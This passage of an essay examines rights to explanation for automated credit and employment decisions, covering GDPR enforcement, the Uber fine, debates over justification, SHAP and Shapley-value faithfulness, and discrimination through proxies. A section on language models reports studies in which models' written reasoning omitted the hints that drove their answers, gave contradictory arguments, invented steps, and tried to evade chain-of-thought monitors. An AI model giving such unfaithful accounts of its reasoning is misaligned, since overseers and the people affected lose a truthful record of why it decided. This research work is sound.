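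There is good evidence that people struggle to use these rights. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that nearly two in five respondents to a Dutch survey did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision. Linklaters' *Dutch Data Protection Authority complaints report 2025* (2026) relays the regulator's finding that organisations regularly answer people's requests for their data late or not at all, which led it to open a formal investigation in early 2026. Platform workers also need to know a good deal about how a platform processes data before they can tell what to ask for, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2023).

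The cases that Metikoš and Ausloos collected show that courts do enforce the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which many scholars had expected to go unenforced. But claimants who won early cases often gained little. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the general weight of each factor, not how the factors had counted in the claimant's own case. *Dun & Bradstreet* raised that standard, and in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

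These court cases are stronger evidence against the complaint that the right is empty than against Edwards and Veale's argument. They were brought by people who persisted, often with an organisation's support, so they don't show how many others gave up or never asked.

### The Uber fine

The largest GDPR penalty so far for automated decisions began with a complaint by a group. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 that authority fined Uber €824,990,000.

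The fine concerned events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud, such as a detour to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. Suspended drivers could not earn through Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of GDPR Article 22, because no human took part in these decisions, and Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. It adds that Uber has since stopped the violations.

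Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company denies that it ever automated permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Sterling reports that the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work, and that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation. But the regulator fined Uber for leaving humans out of the decisions and for telling drivers too little about the automation, not for explaining a particular suspension badly. It could establish both failings without working out how the software weighed a detour against a low rating.

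A regulator can also investigate facts that a claimant cannot check. In the 2021 court case, the drivers lost because they had not disputed Uber's account of its human reviews. The Dutch authority examined the evidence itself and found what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) calls a "complete absence of human intervention". This supports Edwards and Veale's preference for regulators and campaigning organisations over individuals acting alone.

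Regulators, however, have serious limits of their own. This fine came six years after the complaint, and PersonalData.io is now preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, and that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced across Europe has been annulled or is under challenge. Article 22 itself may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

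### Explanation or justification?

Górski thinks the law risks requiring the wrong thing. A bank can run a standard method such as SHAP, send the applicant a list of factors with numbers attached, and claim to have complied. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" because the bank meets a formal requirement but the applicant is no better able to respond.

Górski's alternative relies on a distinction that philosophers of science draw between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or prejudice. The written judgment must set out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the result, but it need not describe what happened in the judge's brain. A judge who relied on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard. The bank should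 state the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and why these together support a refusal.

The invented lender might explain that address changes lowered the applicant's score by two points compared with the average. To justify the refusal, it would add that people who move often have defaulted more in the past, and that it considers this a fair ground for refusing a loan of this size. The applicant could then answer that they moved three times because their employer kept transferring them. American credit law does not require lenders to give this kind of justification.

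Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness and contestability better than seeing how the algorithm works internally does. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. Among regulators, Górski credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

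The evidence that technical explanations fail ordinary borrowers is weaker than Górski's conclusion suggests. Much of it comes from studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of explanation methods, such as text with the influential words marked. These studies are weak evidence of how a borrower would respond to a plain sentence about income.

A greater problem is that a justification can be persuasive yet unrelated to how the decision was made. Suppose the lender's model had refused the applicant mainly because of the missed payment, and the lender then wrote a sensible letter about address changes. The applicant would contest the wrong point and never discover that the payment was somebody else's. Górski suggests that language models could help to write justifications, but acknowledges that they can invent facts and would need a layer of logical rules to support them.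 Using them would make plausible letters easier to produce. Metikoš warns that agreeable explanations can calm people without giving them any real means of resistance, and a well-written justification could do this better than a table of numbers. The applicant therefore needs a true account of what counted against them as well as the lender's reasons for counting it.

### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

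Some philosophers doubt that people have a right to an explanation, whatever the law provides. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) accepts the usual reasons for wanting one, which are to judge whether a decision was fair, keep some control over one's life and notice when a system harms society. But Taylor objects that automated systems may be unable to supply the kind of explanation that would serve these purposes.

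Taylor starts from the idea that explaining an event means identifying something that made a difference to it. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because they lack a long loan history. Citing the lack of history explains the refusal in this sense, and the applicant learns what to change, but not whether the refusal was fair. The bank may count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. To judge fairness, the applicant has to know why loan history matters to the decision.

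Taylor then raises three problems. First, with a complex model, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference to a decision. Second, even when this is possible, a model has no reasons, and Taylor compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. Third, a right has to be worth the burden it places on others, and this one would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, but admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the original aims.

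These problems weaken a legal right less than they seem to, because a regulator can require a different model if nobody can explain the current one's decisions. The Dutch authority's draft guidance takes this approach by requiring organisations to determine whether they will be able to explain an opaque algorithm's automated decisions before they use it. Metikoš hopes that courts will read Article 86 as requiring models that people can follow directly. Such models could be less accurate, though Rudin's results suggest that the loss is often small for credit files.

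Taylor finds no reasons in the model, but the people who built and use it have reasons. Somebody at the bank decided to include loan history and can be asked why. Taylor recognises that a system might have reasons by proxy in this way, but replies that companies usually keep them hidden. A legal duty to disclose is meant to overcome that secrecy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that even an opaque system can support explainable decisions if it has the right role, which cannot be one where humans only check its output. American lenders have carried part of the burden of disclosure since the 1970s, because they must give specific reasons for refusals, but Taylor thinks a full right would require much more.

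Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that most versions of this right fail. They consider a right to an explanation of an individual decision, a right to an explanation of the whole system, and a right based on public reason, the principle that those who hold power over people must justify it in terms everyone could accept. They argue that in most cases the explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science.

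Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. A defender of the right can answer that nobody knows in advance which cases these are. If lenders had to explain only their mistaken refusals, they would have to find the mistakes first, and then they could just correct them. Many procedural rights work the same way, such as the right of every convicted defendant to appeal, although most convictions are sound.

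The Dutch draft guidance mentions a Finnish man whose loan application was refused automatically. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that an audit comparing approval rates by sex and language might have revealed this too. But such an audit would not reveal an error in a single file, such as the wrongly recorded missed payment, because one mistake among thousands of applications barely changes any average. Automated decisions about individuals also differ from general policies in this respect, since a decision can rest on a false fact about one person even when the policy behind it is sound as a whole.

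The most developed defence of the right is Vredenburgh's argument from informed self-advocacy. On this view, an interest creates a right if it is important enough to place duties on others and those duties are not too burdensome. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations of how the rules that institutions apply to them produce decisions and what justifies those rules. Such explanations include the justification that Górski wants and do not require anyone to trace every calculation inside a model.

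Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. A lender that refuses an applicant without being able to tell whether its model's output rests on good grounds has arguably failed to consider the applicant properly, even if the refusal is correct and the applicant never asks about it.

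Vredenburgh's defence applies to institutions that people cannot avoid, so it supports a narrower right than one to have every automated decision explained. It also depends on institutions accurately describing the rules their models apply. If the description is wrong, someone who is told that address changes count heavily against their credit score may stay in an unsuitable flat for no benefit.

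## Do explanations report what the model did?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. The invented lender's formula is faithful by definition, but post-hoc methods may describe a rule that the black box did not use. Their explanations may also differ sharply for two nearly identical applicants, and several different explanations of the same output may each be correct by its own definition.

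Babic and Cohen (2023) trace the problem to how these methods work in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. If LIME's simple model matched the black box in every case, the lender could use the simple model instead, so the two must differ in some cases.

Babic and Cohen illustrate this with a fictitious law school that selects students by admission test score and college grades. Its neural network separates accepted from rejected applicants along a curve, which a straight line approximates closely for test scores around 165. At 175, the line suggests that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires 3.4. A student with a test score of 175 who trusted the line could reapply with a 3.2 average and be rejected again.

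In practice LIME would draw a new line for each applicant, which reduces this error. Babic and Cohen object that applicants then get different accounts of a single rule, and call such explanations "insincere-by-design". This criticism is too strong, because the relative weight of grades and test scores varies along a curve, so truthful local explanations should vary too. The danger is that a student will plan a large improvement using a line that is accurate only near their present scores.

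Explanations can also vary for reasons a reader could not guess. In their 2026 paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues compared a heart patient's SHAP values with those of the 50 most similar patients. In one example, age raised the predicted risk for some of these patients and lowered it for others, even when they were almost the same age. In another, the SHAP values for age rose steadily with age, but raising this patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values of the other features had also changed, which a chart of the values for age alone did not show.

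### Two valid attributions for one score

The version of a method can decide which facts get the blame. Suppose a lender holds two income figures for every applicant, one from the application form and one from the tax office, and the two always agree. Its model uses only the form:

score = 2 × monthly income on the form, in thousands of euros

An applicant earns €1,000 less than average, so their score is 2 points below average. A feature attribution has to divide that 2-point shortfall between the two figures.

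Shapley values depend on how the method fills in absent features. The interventional version fills them in from applicants in general, while the conditional version uses only applicants who share the known values.

| What the method knows | Score against average, interventional | Score against average, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither figure | 0 | 0 |
| Form only | −2 | −2 |
| Tax record only | 0 | −2 |
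| Both figures | −2 | −2 |
| Attribution to the form | −2 | −1 |
| Attribution to the tax record | 0 | −1 |

The two versions differ only when the method is given the tax record but not the form. The interventional version then fills in an average income for the form, and the score stays average because the model doesn't use the tax record. The conditional version uses only data from people with the same low tax record. Their income on the form is also low, so the score is 2 points below average. In the conditional version, whichever figure is added first therefore gets −2 and the other gets 0, so each figure averages −1 across the two orders.

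The conditional version therefore attributes half of the result to the tax record, which the model did not use. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that some researchers regard this as an advantage, because a feature that predicts the ones the model uses also carries information about the decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the interventional version as "true to the model", since it credits only features the model uses.

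Specialists disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk, objecting that the interventional one runs the model on cases that never occur, such as an applicant with an average income on the form and a low one in the tax record. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the application.

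The interventional answer is right here for an applicant who wants to know what the model did. But the lender could just as well have trained a model that uses the tax record and ignores the form. Every applicant would get the same score, yet the interventional attributions would switch to 0 and −2. The conditional attributions would stay at −1 each, which describes neither model correctly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this dilemma is general. When features are correlated and equally good models rely on different ones, no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and put every feature in order.

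Which figure the model uses matters when the two differ. Suppose the tax office records the wrong figure for one applicant. The mistake is harmless if the model uses the form, but the applicant may lose the loan if it uses the tax record. The conditional attribution gives both figures the same weight in either case, so it could lead someone to correct a record that the model never used.

### The impossibility theorems

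An applicant who sees a negative attribution for income will probably conclude that earning more would raise their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for complex models this conclusion can be no better than a guess.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

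If a model's only feature is income and an applicant scores 4 points below average, completeness forces income's attribution to be −4. The attribution measures the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so it is −4 whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem imagines someone who looks at an attribution and then decides whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. Their specificity is the probability that they recognise a rising score, and their sensitivity is the probability that they recognise a falling one, both for the worst-case model. For any complete and linear method,

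$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and someone who always answers "falling" scores 0 and 1. Either strategy reaches the limit without using the attribution, so the attribution has added nothing.

The proof requires that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes cases outside that range. It also requires that the model come from a class rich enough to contain functions made of several straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. The theorem does not hold for the invented lender's weighted sum, where a negative attribution for below-average income does mean that more income would help.

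Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether ordinary models behave as badly as the worst-case theorem allows. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one on credit approval, and three were collections of images. For 20 cases per network, they moved individual features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and recorded how the model's output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these changes about as well as random guessing. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tables, but not consistently. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

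Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then testing it on the model itself. For example, someone who wants to learn whether more income would help an applicant can change the income in the file and run the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can show with over 90% sensitivity whether small changes in ten features affect the output, provided that the output cannot jump too abruptly. A lender or a supervisor with access to the model could easily do this, but an applicant could not.

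*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to counterfactuals. It starts with the set of all models consistent with what the recipient already knows. Learning the decision lets the recipient rule out some of these models. An explanation is informative if it lets them rule out more, in a way that limits how the model could treat other cases.

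By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the most it can ask about one applicant. A deep enough tree can treat any finite list of other applicants in any way and still produce the same SHAP values for the applicant whose decision is being explained. Collecting explanations for more applicants doesn't help. But the same SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows that the tree's depth has a limit.

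Counterfactuals look more reliable because each one states a fact about the model, such as that a bank would approve an applicant at an income of €3,500. But if the model could be any continuous function, that fact covers only one point, and the model might refuse the same person at €3,600. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative for any such model, because it means the model also refuses every closer case. In practice, the software searches for a nearby case but doesn't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

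Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard, asking what a recipient can rule out with certainty and leaving merely probable conclusions to later research. A bank is unlikely to use a model that approves people at €3,500 and refuses them at €3,600, but the applicant has no means of checking. Günther and colleagues still see some use in post-hoc explanations. A developer can investigate a suspicious explanation and drop it if it leads nowhere. Ribeiro and colleagues discovered in this way that their classifier relied on the word "Posting". But an applicant who is told that more savings would have secured the loan may have to save for two years before they can test that explanation.

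*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates SHAP more favourably, giving it 5 out of 5 both for naming only features that influence the output and for naming all of them. LIME gets 2 on each. These scores are the researchers' judgements from reading the literature, and they only rank ten methods against one another. SHAP can rank first and still fail to show whether a higher income would help, the question Bilodeau and colleagues tested.

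### Disagreement and choice

Practitioners had noticed the problem before these theorems appeared. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% reported that explanation methods disagreed in their day-to-day work. For the same applicant and model, one method might rank income as the most important factor, while another might rank address changes first. Krishna and colleagues called for better ways to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones, or for new methods built on shared principles.

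One response was to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train neural networks so that explanation methods agree more often, and lets the developer decide how much weight to give agreement. This spares developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The later proofs also explain why better methods alone could not end the disagreement. Methods that measure different things will give different results, and when features are correlated, even a single question can have several defensible answers.

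If several explanations are valid, whoever produces the explanation can choose among them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a reason not to rely on post-hoc explanations where the two sides have opposing interests. A bank, for example, wants an accurate model and explanations that applicants cannot contest. Because there is no "ground truth" explanation to check the bank's against, the bank can choose the one that suits it.

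In the example with two incomes, a lender whose model used a doubtful tax record could halve the record's apparent influence by reporting correctly calculated conditional Shapley values. Providers can go further and deliberately make explanations misleading, but Bordt and colleagues' argument does not depend on that.

A regulator could remove much of this freedom by prescribing the method, the version and the baseline. The commentary on America's Regulation B partly does this by suggesting a comparison with the average applicant. Fixed rules would stop lenders from picking a convenient explanation and make different lenders' explanations easier to compare, but they would not make an attribution faithful to a complex model.

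### Using models that people can read

Rudin proposes solving this by no longer using black boxes for important decisions about people. With a readable model, nobody has to choose between versions of Shapley values, because people can see from the formula that the lender uses the form and ignores the tax record.

Babic and Cohen defend a milder position. They want companies to use readable models by default, unless a company has evidence that an opaque model suits the task better. They oppose a general ban on black boxes because it could reduce accuracy and hold back innovation. In organ allocation and criminal justice, though, they would give up some accuracy to make the grounds for a decision visible.

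Babic and Cohen also reject the comparison with judges, whose written reasons need not reveal their real motives. They argue that courts tolerate this because judges often do not know their own motives and so cannot be required to disclose them. That excuse does not apply to a readable model, since anyone can see the actual grounds for its output.

Using only readable models could reduce accuracy, and by how much is partly a mathematical question. Babic and Cohen cite an argument by Dziugaite and colleagues that readable models are only a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model may be worse than the best model overall. Rudin replies that when many different models perform about equally well on a task, at least one of them is probably readable. Both arguments can be right, because the first does not establish how large the loss would be.

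Experiments suggest that readable models often lose little accuracy on data in tables. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so a person can inspect each one on a chart. The researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

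Black boxes have also improved. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that matched the best black box a few years ago may therefore not match today's. Babic and Cohen's default handles this sensibly, because a lender that wanted to use the new network would have to measure the improvement.

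Even a readable model does not show whether other models would have done equally well. The lender's formula shows that it relies on the form, but not that a model relying on the tax record would have matched it. An applicant whose tax record is better than their form might want to know this.

### Publishing guarantees with the explanation

Another reply is to keep the complex model and require the provider to state how far each explanation holds. Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards for this purpose in 2026, partly in response to their own negative results.

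Their example for a loan applicant uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card suggests that an applicant with no savings should open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. An ordinary counterfactual would include only this advice. The card also states that the advice holds for any larger amount, that housing and other loans make no difference, and that the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account. It lists a new job and a change in the number of dependants as things that might alter the decision. The checking account condition looks odd, but because the card states it, the applicant at least knows to ask about it.

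Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual explanation is informative if it comes with a range of surrounding values for which the model always approves. The explanation also has to state how large that range is, since a guarantee that covers only tiny changes is of little use.

A card designed for doctors using SHAP takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, varies each patient's age in the model, and shows the largest and smallest resulting changes in predicted risk. If the gap between them is wide, the doctor can see that the SHAP values for age do not show how age affects the prediction. The card does not provide a better explanation in that case, but it prevents a false conclusion.

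Nobody yet knows whether applicants would understand such cards, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Because the provider writes the card, a supervisor would have to check the guarantees, but a precise promise about a range of values is easier to test than a list of attributions. Guarantees are easiest to establish for simple models. The provider can read the range off a shallow decision tree, but proving that a large neural network approves everyone within a range can take a lot of computation. A duty to publish guarantees might therefore encourage lenders to use the simpler models that Rudin recommends.

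### Language models that state their own reasons

Large language models can produce an explanation without a separate method. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and any of them will give reasons on request. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's advice no longer works where institutions have already built their procedures around these models, because a decision tree cannot do what a language model does. This is a fair point about reading letters and medical notes, but it is weaker for credit files, because they are already tables and a lender can still decide not to use a language model.

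A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, even though it looks like a direct record of the process. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) of the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Claude's unfaithful accounts were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

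Because the researchers planted the hints themselves, they knew what the explanation should contain, but the hints were artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and then, separately, asked the same question with the two things swapped. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictory reasoning was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

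Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus did very well on one test and badly on the other. The swapped questions detect unfaithful reasoning only when a model contradicts itself, so a model that consistently marked down people who move often, and always gave some other reason, would pass. Hints reveal influences that the model leaves out, and similar omissions could hide bias when a language model screens job applicants. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages do not describe current ones. But the experiments show that fluent and consistent reasoning is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

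Written reasoning is more dependable when a model cannot solve the problem without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that on such tasks models could hide what they were doing only with considerable help. This is encouraging for long calculations and complicated plans. But a language model can probably judge a short credit file without writing anything down, so its stated reasons for refusing credit would deserve less trust.

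*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model's answer described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. In another test, they gave the model a hard problem with a suggested answer and found that it worked backwards from the suggestion to invent an intermediate step that led there.

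Inspecting a model's internals provides evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Researchers can also switch components off and see whether the output changes as predicted, a check that a SHAP value alone does not provide. But much of this work is done on a simplified replacement for the original model, which may not imitate it faithfully. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Inspection also requires access to the model's internals, which applicants and most of the organisations that help them do not have.

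Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents, and leaving the decision to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify in advance. The network would work out, for example, whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and a claimant could challenge any step. Nobody has yet tested this design at scale, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables remains an unsolved problem. If the language model misread a letter about a claimant's job, the network could reach the wrong decision even though its calculations were correct.

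## Can an explanation show that a model discriminates?

Suppose the invented lender publishes its formula, so that its explanations are perfectly faithful. Someone who earns the average €3,000 a month and has missed one payment starts with 6 − 3 = 3 points and loses one for each address change. The threshold is 1, so the lender approves anyone with this income and payment record who has moved at most twice.

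The lender does business in a port and a capital city. In each city, 100 people from ethnic group A and 100 from group B apply with exactly this income and payment record. In the port, most members of group B rent, so they move more often.

| City | Group A: moved at most twice | Group B: moved at most twice | B's approval rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.57 |
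| Capital | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1 |

An applicant who has moved three times scores 0 in either city. In both, the explanation includes the same formula, an attribution of −2 for address changes relative to the lender's average applicant, and the counterfactual that the lender would have approved the applicant with one fewer move. Even someone who collected all 200 explanations from the port could not work out the ratio without learning which group each applicant belonged to.

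Whether a rule disadvantages a group therefore depends on both the rule and the population. If rents rose in the capital and members of group B had to move more often, the ratio there would fall too, even though the lender had changed nothing.

American lawyers often compare such ratios with the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under the guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so 0.57 would count. But the agencies wrote it for employers, not lenders, and it is only a rule of thumb. An employer can still justify a practice that produces a lower ratio, and a practice can be unlawful even if its ratio is above 0.8. The ratio can also mislead when there are few applicants. If the port had only ten applicants from each group and the lender approved seven from one and four from the other, the ratio would again be 0.57, but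 a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

### Leaving out the protected characteristic

The lender could truthfully say that it never asks about ethnicity. A feature attribution that credits only the features the model uses would give ethnicity zero for every applicant, even though the ratio in the port is 0.57.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles and sorted their claims about how explanations help fairness into seven types. Many of the claims were vague about which kind of fairness they meant. Some articles took a low attribution for a characteristic such as race to guarantee that a model approves groups at equal rates. Deck and colleagues object that a low attribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal approval rates.

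The port example shows why deleting the ethnicity field is not sufficient. Deletion removes little information, because address changes carry some of what the field would have held.

A lender's model does not have to ignore ethnicity to bring approval rates closer together. Suppose that short leases force group B's tenants to move, and that those who have moved four times repay as reliably as members of group A who have moved twice. A lender that knew each applicant's group could ignore two of a group B tenant's moves. Ethnicity would then have a large attribution, but the approval rates would be closer together. Deck and colleagues give a similar example about university admissions, where test scores can mean different things for different groups because some families can pay for training and repeat attempts. American credit law would prohibit the lender's correction as disparate treatment,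 even if it narrowed the gap.

Proxies are also much older than machine learning. Warner and Sloan (2021), in *Making Artificial Intelligence Transparent*, cite a history of American credit reporting in which repeated studies found that the best predictors of repayment included time at the current address, time in the current job and having a telephone at home. Warner and Sloan take almost every feature to be a proxy for something. For instance, the share of a credit limit that someone has used presumably stands in for whether they will have enough money to pay. So an investigator learns little from finding that address changes are a proxy. Address changes may stand in for unsettled finances, ethnicity or both, and their weight in the formula is −1 in every case.

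Warner and Sloan call a system transparent for a regulatory purpose if regulators have an explanation of its predictions that is adequate for that purpose. They argue that being able to explain each prediction in terms people understand is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency in this sense. By that test, the published formula is adequate for checking the arithmetic of a refusal but not for finding the gap in the port. They also describe a woman named Sally whose credit rating is poor because she spent heavily to save her daughter's life. Even if the rating is accurate and Sally knows exactly how the bureau calculated it, people can disagree about whether it is fair.

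The zero for ethnicity also depends on the version of the attribution method. Suppose applicants in the port have moved twice on average, members of group B have moved three times on average, and the groups are otherwise alike. A member of group B who has moved four times scores 2 points below the port's average. The interventional version of Shapley values attributes all of this to address changes. The conditional version, if given the applicant's ethnicity as well, takes into account that knowing the group alone would lower the expected score by 1 point:

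| Order in which the method learns the facts | Ethnicity | Address changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity first | −1 | −1 |
| Address changes first | 0 | −2 |
| Average (conditional version) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Interventional version | 0 | −2 |

A campaigner could cite −0.5 and the lender could cite 0, and both would have calculated correctly, although the model never uses ethnicity.

### What would have happened to the same person?

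A model can also approve two groups at equal rates while judging them by different standards. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. A comparison of approval rates would miss this. They propose that explanations are fair if

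$$P(E\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\;A=a)=P(E\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\;A=b)$$

where *E* is the explanation a person receives, *X*<sub>rel</sub> stands for the features relevant to the task, and *A* is the person's group. Among people with the same relevant features, each explanation should be equally common in every group. The relevant features exclude the protected characteristic and its proxies.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that nobody can establish this kind of fairness from observational data, such as a lender's records, without making causal assumptions. Each applicant appears in the records as a member of only one group, so nobody can tell from them whether a tenant from group B who moved three times would have moved as often if they had belonged to group A. Changing "B" to "A" in the file doesn't help, because the lender's formula ignores that field and the recorded number of moves is still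 three.

Their formula compares groups, not imaginary versions of one person, so an investigator with good records could calculate both sides of it. But someone must first decide which features are relevant, and that decision rests on a causal assumption. In the port, the same data and explanations can lead to either result. If address changes are relevant, the lender passes the test, since everyone with the same income, missed payments and moves gets the same explanation. If address changes are a proxy, the lender fails, because among people with the same income and payment record, 60% of group B but only 30% of group A are told that their moves led to the refusal.

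According to Deck and colleagues, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the imaginary comparison makes sense. They argue that the features that causal diagrams treat as effects of sex are part of what sex means socially, so one cannot change a person's sex in the comparison and hold the rest of their life constant.

Popoola and Sheppard also prove that methods that see only a model's inputs and outputs can be deceived. Somebody could build a model that behaves fairly on the artificial cases such a method tests but unfairly on real applicants, and its explanations would match those of a fair model. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can never certify fair reasoning. The proof shows that such models can exist but doesn't show that lenders use them, and an auditor who reran real applications would be harder to deceive.

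One way to handle the causal assumption is to state it openly. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) presents a method that flags features acting as unjustified proxies in a single decision, with examples from German credit data. The method relies on background knowledge about "aptitude", a quality that matters for the task and does not depend on group membership. It matches people of equal aptitude across groups. In the port, someone would have to specify how many moves by a group B tenant indicate the same reliability as two moves by a member of group A. The lender and its critics could then argue about that number directly.

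### Do people notice when a model is unfair?

The people who read explanations are often loan officers or recruiters who make the final decision with a model's help. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help such people notice and correct bias.

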